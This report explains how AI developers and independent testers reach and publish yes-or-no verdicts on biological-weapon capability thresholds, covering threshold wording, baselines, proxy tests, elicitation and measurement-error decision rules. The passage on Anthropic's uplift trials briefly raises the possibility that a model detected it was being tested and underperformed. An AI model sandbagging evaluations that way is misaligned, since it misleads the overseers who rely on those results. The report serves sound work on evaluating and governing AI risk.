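# Yes-or-no verdicts on whether an AI model has crossed a biological capability threshold

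## What a threshold verdict says and who issues one

A threshold verdict is a public statement that an AI model has or has not reached a stated level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind issue them for several kinds of danger. In biology, which the companies usually group with chemistry, the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon.

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The verdict on biology is that both models meet the "High threshold for Biological and Chemical capabilities" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

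A reader can infer several things from that half-sentence if they know OpenAI's two capability levels in biology, High and Critical. High means, roughly, that a model can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI's rules require matching safeguards before it releases such a model. So OpenAI thinks the two models can give that help, and the safeguards are in place if it kept to its rules. Presumably neither model reached Critical, the upper level, which concerns experts making new threats, since OpenAI would probably have announced that.

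The reader does not learn how far past High the models are, how close they came to Critical, or how sure OpenAI is of either. Astra and Sol have the same label in biology but may not be equally capable there. OpenAI did separate them on AI self-improvement, where only Astra reached High. In July, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" its models as High, and in November it wrote that the new ones "meet" the level. The change could reflect stronger evidence or just different drafting. The distinction matters because when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

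Mowshowitz went through the GPT-6.2 card and found that results on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly since the previous model, while those on the Critical-level tests had risen slightly. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical label, but was "not so confident that they don't". Readers could not have learned about these changes, or the uncertainty over the Critical label, from the word "High" alone.

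### Why testers work with substitutes

The level used in a verdict is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI has described its thresholds as a guide for identifying progress in capability and then planning how to respond.

In biology, the companies mostly want to know a model's uplift, the extra success a person has with the model compared with other available tools. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also have the model, and 25 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the company had set its threshold at 20 points, the model would fall 5 points short, and that distance is the margin. A company that takes its results at face value would issue the same "no" for an uplift of 19 points as for 1 point.

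Nobody can directly test the ability these thresholds describe, because untrained volunteers would have to try to make a weapon that could kill a great many people. If they succeeded, the test would have produced the weapon the threshold exists to prevent, and a failure would show only that this group failed on this occasion. Some of the thresholds also cover using the weapon, and no protocol could permit a test of that.

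Even when a test is safe to run, a precise account of which steps the model helps with and which obstacles remain would be an information hazard, meaning true information that helps someone do harm.

Testers therefore rely on proxy tests, which are safe tests whose results stand in for a dangerous ability that cannot be tested directly. In one example, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), a firm called Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, in work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. But the three organisms were harmless, and the laboratory was a simulation. To draw a conclusion about weapons from the result, one has to assume that success in simulation carries over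 to a real bench, that skill with a harmless organism carries over to a dangerous one, and that what a model does alone in a well-equipped facility bears on what a person could do with its help. OpenAI conceded that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for what would count as concerning uplift on this test, so the result can inform a verdict but can't decide it.

Other proxies are less direct. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. This tests scientific judgement, which is relevant to weapons only to the extent that good judgement about experiments would also help someone make one.

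Every proxy result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it could have answered correctly, so testers often use a version without the usual safeguards (OpenAI calls this "railfree"). The amount of reasoning a model does before answering also matters. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported curves of performance against reasoning effort instead of single scores. A "no" is very weak evidence if testers made little effort to elicit the capability, and readers can't tell from the verdict alone how much effort they made.

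### The levels at three companies, and what follows from them

The table paraphrases each company's levels. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 for short, come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026.

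| Company | Level | What a model at this level could do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help novices make known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable experts to make dangerous new threats | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls, continual attack testing, security controls |
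| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards | A written safety argument, which a governance body must approve before general release |

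The companies keep revising these texts, so a verdict makes sense only alongside the version it was based on. Anthropic put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The fourth, in May, changed the definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. It may have been one, but a "not CB-2" verdict from April would still be based on different wording from one issued in June.

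The OpenAI rows need more caution. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework, after Astra came near the Critical level for cybersecurity. A reader who uses the version 2 wording to interpret a later verdict therefore needs to know which version OpenAI applied. Google DeepMind (2025) has updated its announcement to say that it is adding "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains from April 2026, and that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

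In practice, reaching a level mostly changes the safeguards around the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the models to behave safely, used classifiers to monitor the two larger models' answers during generation and stop unsafe ones, scanned certain conversations in real time, and looked for suspicious patterns across conversations. It reserved the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities for trusted defenders. OpenAI admits that such measures can get in the way of harmless users, so a "yes" has a drawback for the company that issues it.

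At Google the stated consequence is stronger. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told the news site Axios that if a model were reaching a critical level without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". She seems to mean public launches. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) also reports that Google's framework treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release. The summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, likewise describes the governance body's approval as a condition for general availability.

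Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For CB-2, the industry recommendation is a strong argument that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophe with the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth level on the research organisation RAND's scale, but the policy lists no such security level among the company's own plans for CB-2. Anthropic also says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's High level is similarly loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

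These company documents are voluntary, but they have influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to frameworks of this kind.

### Who issues the verdict

Most verdicts come from the model's developer, which has the model and its unreleased versions, the test results, and staff who know how to get the best performance out of it. But the developer also wrote the threshold and has a product to sell. One analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the company's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Much the same applies whenever a single company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

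Independent testers also assess models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is unusually clear about the terms. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI offered suggestions on elicitation, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio's judgement therefore came from outside the developer, but it depended on OpenAI for the model, the timetable and some of the know-how.

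In the published results, an early version of Astra with its biological filters switched off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory virology. That was roughly three points above the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. The new model did worse than its predecessor on two other knowledge tests, and SecureBio judged the changes mixed overall, with no distinct step up. The scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure what it knows, and an ordinary user would get less from it with the full safeguards on. The scores also don't show whether the model is High or Critical, because a model can beat experts at answering questions by a wide margin and still help a novice in the lab less than that gap suggests.

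Governments are the remaining kind of issuer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a government department, tests models with their safeguards disabled and publishes some of its findings. In cybersecurity, for example, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models were able to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. That result alone does not establish whether either model crossed any company's threshold. A government can also act on a model's capabilities without publishing a judgement. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners.

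### Bare and documented verdicts

A bare verdict is one published with no scores, margin or statement of confidence. King's remarks to Axios in July 2026 come close to this. She said Google had not yet reached the critical threshold and cited the evaluations the company runs throughout development. Her remarks, as reported in the article, did not include how near the models were to the threshold.

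The GPT-6.2 verdict, by contrast, comes with supporting evidence. According to Turner, the biology material is on pages 7 to 22 of the system card, with separate sets of tests for the High and Critical thresholds, so readers can dispute OpenAI's conclusion. The large developers now mostly publish verdicts this way, inside long system cards or risk reports, rather than as one-word rulings.

The bare verdict still matters, partly because many people will only see it second-hand. The day after the GPT-6.2 launch, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gave readers the biology rating as a one-word label in place of sixteen pages, which is reasonable for a one-minute news item.

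A long card can also contain a bare verdict, and this tends to happen where the evidence is most sensitive. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of Astra without safeguards, using open-ended prompts that an attacker without special knowledge might start from. They worked under tight security and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI explained that publishing specific findings could itself pose a safety risk, and printed only the experts' overall judgement, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The passage that Turner quotes gives no count of attempts and no comparison with an earlier model. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold these, but the exercise bears on new threats, the subject of the Critical level, so outsiders get the least evidence on the question where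 a mistake would do the most harm.

Anyone issuing a verdict, or deciding how far to trust one, can ask what it reveals and to whom, what it hides, and whether outsiders can check it. A verdict of "High" is useful to the public, but an attacker can also learn from it that the model may be worth trying. Most importantly, the verdict hides how far the model was from the threshold and how confident the testers were. SecureBio could check part of OpenAI's assessment of Astra because it had access to the model for two and a half weeks, but everyone outside the testing group has to take OpenAI's word for the two pandemic experts' judgement.

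## Defining the threshold and the model under test before testing

The meaning of a yes-or-no verdict depends on how the threshold is defined. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 differ in several ways, though they are easy to confuse because both concern people with modest training making a known weapon. Both definitions also have gaps that testers must fill with their own judgement.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording, phrase by phrase

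OpenAI classes a model as High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The assistance is measured against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The full wording appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which compares the thresholds of the industry body's members as of May 2025. CB-1, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy them.

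OpenAI and Anthropic differ on who receives the model's help. OpenAI's novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* uses the phrase "people with minimal expertise", which sounds like a less capable group. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A mathematics graduate who has never worked in a laboratory fits Anthropic's description but arguably lacks the "relevant" background in OpenAI's. If one tester recruited mathematics graduates and another recruited biology graduates, the mathematicians might fail with or without the model because they lack hands-on skill, while the biologists might succeed far more often with it. The testers would then issue opposite verdicts, even though both had followed CB-1 as written.

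The baseline matters even more. OpenAI sets it at 2021. Anthropic's current CB-1 text has no baseline, although the version the Forum recorded in 2025 compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for people with funding and up to a year to spend. In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each of three groups, 5 succeed with 2021 tools, 21 with everything public today, including rival AI models, and 25 with the new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 4 over the current ones. If the threshold is 10 points, the model crosses it under the first baseline but not the second, and either baseline is defensible under the current CB-1 text.

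Neither kind of baseline is clearly right. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, a fixed year keeps the standard from shifting as general tools improve, but may become too inflexible over time. With a moving baseline, five models in a row could each add 4 points to what was already public, 20 points in all, and none would get a "yes". A model can cross a threshold set against a fixed baseline even if it adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere. A 2021 baseline is also awkward to run in 2026, since the control group needs a search engine without AI answers.

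The definitions also differ in what the person must be able to do. OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. Read literally, a model that helped people make a weapon but not use it could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Anthropic's CB-1. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and sets no fixed size. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

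Neither company has put a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", or said what testers should measure, which could be the share of people who succeed, the hours they save or the quality of their plans. The evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 suggested that the model's information could save even experts substantial time. A tester who measures hours saved could call that significant help, while one who counts completed projects would need more evidence.

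Anthropic has run into this problem with its upper level, CB-2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic concedes that if the CB-2 wording is taken "at face value", "many models already" give significant help towards novel weapons. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risk it had in mind, and its verdict was "no". In May it reworded CB-2 and removed the phrase about significant help. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but someone who had read only the policy would have expected a "yes" from the same evidence.

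### An attempt at a common threshold

Anterola, of Brown University, and his co-authors, one of them at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, published their paper in July 2026. They want a minimum threshold that all companies could share and outsiders could audit. Their common unit is expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this for each route to an attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and can be higher if the company publishes the weights for anyone to download.

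The paper has no figures for attempts or casualties in biology, so the following numbers are invented. With 2 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success and 10,000 casualties per success, the expected harm is 20 casualties a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 0.3%, expected harm rises by 40, to 60. Restricting the model to vetted users, with an exposure factor of 0.1, would cut the added harm to 4. So the verdict on a model can change with its release plan if the threshold is defined by harm, but should not if it is defined by capability.

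The companies' thresholds already differ in this way. Anterola and colleagues compared them and found that the lower thresholds converge in wording, since all three describe help for people of limited skill or means with known weapons. But Google DeepMind's version refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" and to an actor's resources, and does not mention expertise. The upper thresholds differ more, and Google DeepMind had no equivalent. They also found that OpenAI had not yet turned its upper threshold, Critical, into published tests, though OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 presented the biology tests as ruling that level out.

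The paper estimates an attack's chance of success by dividing it into six stages and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. Where an attacker has alternative routes through a stage, the paper combines their chances. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of getting through, so counting only one makes an attack look harder than it is. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, and the paper argues that large gains there may do little to raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain hard.

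However, this holds only in absolute terms under the paper's own formula. If four stages have success chances of 25%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the overall chance is 0.1%. A model that raises only the first stage, to 75%, raises the overall chance to 0.3%. One tester could report that success tripled, another that it rose by 0.2 percentage points, and they could reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. In the expected-harm example above, this "small" change accounted for all 40 casualties. A threshold therefore has to be defined as either a ratio or a difference.

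For cyberattacks, the authors do propose a working threshold: a model crosses it by completing a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network at least once, with a fixed testing setup and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). They fix the budget because performance keeps rising as models use more tokens, so a model that never succeeds at one budget might succeed at a larger one. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

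They could not do the same for biology. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all hypothetical, and nobody can check them against past events. They also found no biological test that covers the full chain, has been validated across the field and still has room for scores to rise. The nearest candidates were Anthropic's expert uplift trials. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' raw scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the twofold threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. Evaluators judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anthropic reported these figures without confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials. Opus 4.6's lower rating could be noise, or the model may have detected that it was being tested and underperformed.

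For biology, they offer a specification for a future threshold. It would require a set rise in the chance of success, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, with the gains concentrated in the hard physical and hands-on stages. The expert estimates it needs for those stages do not exist yet. This result is fairly modest but useful for anyone tempted to put a precise number on High or CB-1 now.

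Anthropic seems to agree about the difficulty. Anterola and colleagues quote its April card, where Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes even CB-1, and the June card has almost the same remark. The paper also suggests that Anthropic planned to rewrite CB-1, but the threshold's wording is unchanged in version 3.4.

### Tests named in advance or overall judgement

Even if nobody can write a numerical threshold for the danger itself, a company can name tests in advance and use the results to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic took this approach in 2023. The changelog in its policy shows that it dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, before version 3, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and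 that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question either, partly because more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished.

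Results on SecureBio's virology test support Anthropic here. If a company had promised to declare a threshold crossed once a model beat human experts on the test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would have met that condition by scoring about 30% against the experts' 22%. Yet Anterola and colleagues list GPT-4o as giving no significant uplift. Every strong model since would also have received a "yes", so the verdict would have stopped being informative. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends deciding on cumulative evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to be decisive.

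The case against the move is mainly about accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they had kept their commitments. Vague frameworks are also harder to violate, which matters legally because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework.

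Anthropic's history provides a good argument for naming tests. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some specified tasks, left out basic elicitation techniques in some tests, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had little effect on safety. But it could list them only because the policy had been specific. Replacing one test with another no longer counts as a departure if the policy calls only for an overall judgement.

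The failures Anthropic describes are a reason to replace tests as models improve, but a much weaker reason to decide how to weigh the tests after seeing the results. A developer could write down the question, the tests and the decision rule before each round of testing, keep them fixed for that model, and publish its reasons when it changes them for the next one. That would take far less foresight than the 2023 policy required, and experts could still judge evidence that doesn't fit the plan, provided the developer labels it as outside the plan.

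### Whether end-state thresholds favour "not crossed"

CB-1 and CB-2 both describe an end state in which a person or team has a working weapon. One objection to such thresholds is that they bias the verdict toward "no", because testers need evidence about every step to justify a "yes", while a single missing or doubtful step is enough for a "no".

Suppose a model crosses the threshold only if it can do all six steps of a task, and testers have a 90% chance of recognising each ability it has, independently of the others. If the model can do all six steps, testers will credit it with all of them only 53% of the time, so nearly half the verdicts will be mistaken noes. If it can do only five, and testers have a 10% chance of wrongly crediting it with the sixth, they will mistakenly say yes about 6% of the time.

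The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 in June 2026 fits the objection fairly well. In a defensive plant biology exercise, two of three teams of generalist biologists using the model outperformed all three specialist teams. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-funded expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances. It still answered "no" because the model was weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors, but it called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

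Those weaknesses do matter, though, because CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading specialist, and a team would presumably hire one for exactly those skills. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, also supported the same verdict on the successor model. It found a crossing unlikely on the public evidence, but criticised Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking a third party to check.

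CB-1 is a harder case for the objection. It also describes an end state, but Anthropic has treated models as having CB-1 capabilities without being able to establish that they do. It did this for Mythos 5, then for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI similarly applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence. The result depends on what a company does by default when the evidence is incomplete, so end-state wording alone doesn't produce a "no". Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic had to show that a model was far from the threshold, so a gap in the evidence counted towards "yes". The current policy requires it only to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold.

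Cost may explain part of the difference. Anthropic wrote that it could put the lower level's safeguards in place on its own at reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to do so for higher levels. A precautionary "yes" is easier to give when the safeguards already exist. The effect on safety may have been smaller than the verdicts suggest, because Anthropic added new biology filters to the public version of Mythos 5 despite the "no".

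The objection seems to hold for the upper thresholds but not as a general rule. An issuer can reduce the bias by deciding beforehand whether "yes" or "no" requires proof, or by adding warning levels below the end state. It should also count a missing step towards "no" only if the people described in the threshold could not supply that step themselves. The team in Anthropic's CB-2 example has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes, so a missing step that such a team could easily supply is weak evidence for "no".

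### What the verdict has to name

A precise threshold is not much use if readers can't tell what the testers tested. A verdict should name at least these things:

- The model version, including any earlier version that testers used in its place. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran the expert exercises with people attempting weapons-related work, and the automated CB-1 tests, on an earlier version. It expected the final model to be broadly similar but did not compare the two directly.
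- The tools and the budget. On one automated test of Mythos 5.1, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The outside reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times more resources, so the model may have been capable of a higher score.
- Whether the safeguards were on or off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters for biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement. "Does not cross" could be true of the filtered product and false of the model underneath.
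- The version of the threshold, the date up to which the evidence runs, and the events that would make the verdict lapse.

A report needs to state the date its information covers as well as its publication date. Anthropic's periodic risk reports now have a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, and the company guarantees their completeness only up to that date.

A "no" verdict should lapse whenever someone could plausibly get more out of the model than the testers did. Further training can make this possible, and so can a new laboratory tool, a larger budget or a better prompting method, even when the weights are unchanged. If the verdict assumed working safeguards, a reliable way around them or theft of the weights also ends it. A "yes" verdict about the model without safeguards lasts longer because the weights do not get weaker. If the threshold is defined against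 a moving baseline, however, even that verdict can expire once everyone has equally good tools.

Companies have used both elapsed time and capability gains to decide when to reassess their models. From October 2024, Anthropic scheduled a comprehensive reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also reflects better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. For models used only internally, its policy has a 30-day trigger for risks from misalignment and automated research, but not for biology. A public "no" on biological capability therefore may not cover the models the company is using internally.

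### A vague threshold rewritten

Suppose a developer starts with this threshold: "The model significantly helps novices with difficult biological work." The table defines each part in terms a tester can apply. All the details are invented, and the task is a harmless stand-in.

| Vague part | What the developer fixes before testing |
|---|---|
| "The model" | Model A, release 3.1, safeguards off, with web search and 5 million tokens per person |
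| "significantly helps" | At least 15 percentage points more people succeed |
| Compared with what (missing) | A search engine and the software available in December 2021, without a language model |
| "novices" | People with a biology degree and no laboratory job since graduating, working alone |
| "difficult biological work" | One harmless laboratory task, which an outside panel chose beforehand, finished within ten working days |

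The developer tests 100 people in each group. Eight succeed without the model and 20 succeed with it. Under the vague wording, one tester could say "yes" because success more than doubled, and another could say "no" because 80% of the people with the model still failed. Under the rewritten wording, taking the result at face value, both have to say "no" because the difference of 12 percentage points is too small. The published verdict could read: "As of 1 December 2026, Model A release 3.1, tested with safeguards off and the tools listed, did not reach version 2 of our novice threshold. This verdict expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if we retrain the model, connect it to new laboratory tools or learn of a method that gets substantially better performance from it."

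The rewritten question is narrower than the original. The developer still has to argue that success at the harmless task is relevant to weapons, and to justify a threshold of 15 points rather than 10, since this result would have been a "yes" at 10. But critics can now dispute those two choices without first having to guess what the developer meant by "significantly".

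## Turning test results into a yes or a no

The invented Model A fell short of its threshold because its measured uplift was 12 percentage points and the developer had required 15. But each group had only 100 people, so chance differences in who took part give the measured uplift a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of about 5 points. On those figures, there is roughly a 27% chance that the true uplift was 15 points or more. The developer needs a rule for deciding cases like this, and choosing the rule after seeing the result would in effect let it choose the verdict.

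Laboratories that certify weights, electrical parts and food samples have long had the same problem of deciding whether an item meets a specification when the measurement is imperfect. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) that specialists know as JCGM 106, sets out the mathematics. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditors, turns the mathematics into practical advice. Neither guide deals with AI, and some of their assumptions fail badly in biology, but most of the arithmetic still applies.

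### Choosing the proxy tests

A test is worth including only if some possible result would change the verdict. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biology testing of eight AI developers. It found that a model that does badly on question-and-answer tests probably adds little risk, while one that does well might add a lot or not much, because such tests leave out most of the practical difficulty of the work. These tests can therefore support a "no" fairly well, provided the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's full abilities, but they are weak support for a "yes".

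Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's virology test was a more informative proxy than the two other common public tests, because it targets the practical know-how that people need to fix experiments. In one of the other tests, the model has to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct version, so a model that can find the errors doesn't remove an obstacle that anyone faces.

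The choice also depends on whom the threshold describes. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends starting with what a given person or group already has and asking which missing piece the model supplies. A novice may lack hands-on skill that a funded laboratory already has, so a test of troubleshooting advice could matter much more for a novice threshold than for an expert one.

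Testers should also check that the pass mark is reachable. In one planning trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the mark for "significant additional risk" at five times that score. Ho and Berg pointed out that this seems to require a score of 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of the scale, so the mark may have made sense, but if the scale stopped at 100%, the trial could never have produced a "yes". A test has the opposite problem if every recent model scores near the maximum, because it can no longer produce a "no".

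### Estimating the error

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on a test of 100 harmless tasks. The quantity of interest is the model's true rate, meaning the share it would complete if the supply of similar tasks were endless. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks,

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model completes 45 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 50% threshold is about one standard error above the score. If the developer considered every true completion rate equally likely before the test (a "flat prior"), there is roughly a 16% chance that the true rate is at or above 50%.

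A second model completes 20 tasks. Its standard error is 4 points, so the threshold is 7.5 standard errors away, and the chance that its true rate reaches 50% is below one in a billion. If the developer only compares each score with 50%, it announces "not crossed" for both models. Readers can't tell which verdict has about a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

The 16% depends on two assumptions that developers can easily get wrong. One is the flat prior. Developers usually know something beforehand from the previous model's results and how much more training the new one had. Suppose this evidence pointed to a true rate of about 55%, give or take 5 points. Combining it with the score of 45% gives a best estimate of 50% and an even chance that the model has crossed. If the earlier evidence had pointed to 35%, also give or take 5 points, the chance would be about 0.2%. Capabilities have mostly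 risen from one model to the next, so a flat prior probably understates the chance that a new model has crossed if its predecessor was already close.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Test writers often produce several variations on one problem, and a model that can do one variation can usually do the rest. If the 100 tasks were 20 problems in five versions each, and the model always passed or failed all five together, the standard error would be 11 points and the chance of a crossing about 33%. Running the same tasks ten times wouldn't fix this, because repeats average out the model's inconsistency but don't add to the 20 problems.

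### Applying a decision rule

The simplest decision rule compares the score with the threshold and ignores measurement error. Metrologists call this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", the latter because the maker and the buyer of an item each bear some of the risk of a wrong decision. OIML notes that when a measured value is right at the limit, either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

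The usual remedy is a guard band, a range of scores just below the threshold that do not count as a pass, which here means "not crossed". To be 95% confident that a passing model is below the threshold, a developer sets the band at 1.64 standard errors, or 8.2 points here. A model then has to score below 41.8% to pass, which means completing at most 41 of the 100 tasks. The model that scored 20% still gets "not crossed", but the model that scored 45% no longer does. If the rule allows only two answers, the developer has to give the second model a precautionary classification of "crossed", even though it is more likely than not below the threshold.

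The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict under each rule for models with different true rates.

| True success rate | Wrong verdict would be | Simple acceptance | 95% guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | "Not crossed" | 13% | 0.3% |
| 50% | "Not crossed" | 46% | 4% |
| 45% | "Crossed" | 18% | 76% |
| 40% | "Crossed" | 3% | 38% |
| 30% | "Crossed" | under 0.1% | under 1% |

The guard band nearly eliminates wrong passes but causes many wrong fails among models just below the threshold. OIML calls these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, and shows that for a fixed test, reducing one always increases the other. A better test can reduce both. With 400 independent tasks, the standard error halves, the guard band shrinks to 4.1 points, and a score of 45% passes. A guard band tied to the standard error therefore gives developers a reason to run larger tests, whereas under simple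 acceptance they can make the same claim with a small, noisy test as with a large one.

A developer could also narrow its guard band by underestimating its own error. The World Anti-Doping Agency deals with this by basing its guard band on a fixed maximum uncertainty for all its laboratories, according to ILAC. A regulator or an industry body could set such a maximum for AI developers that use a common test.

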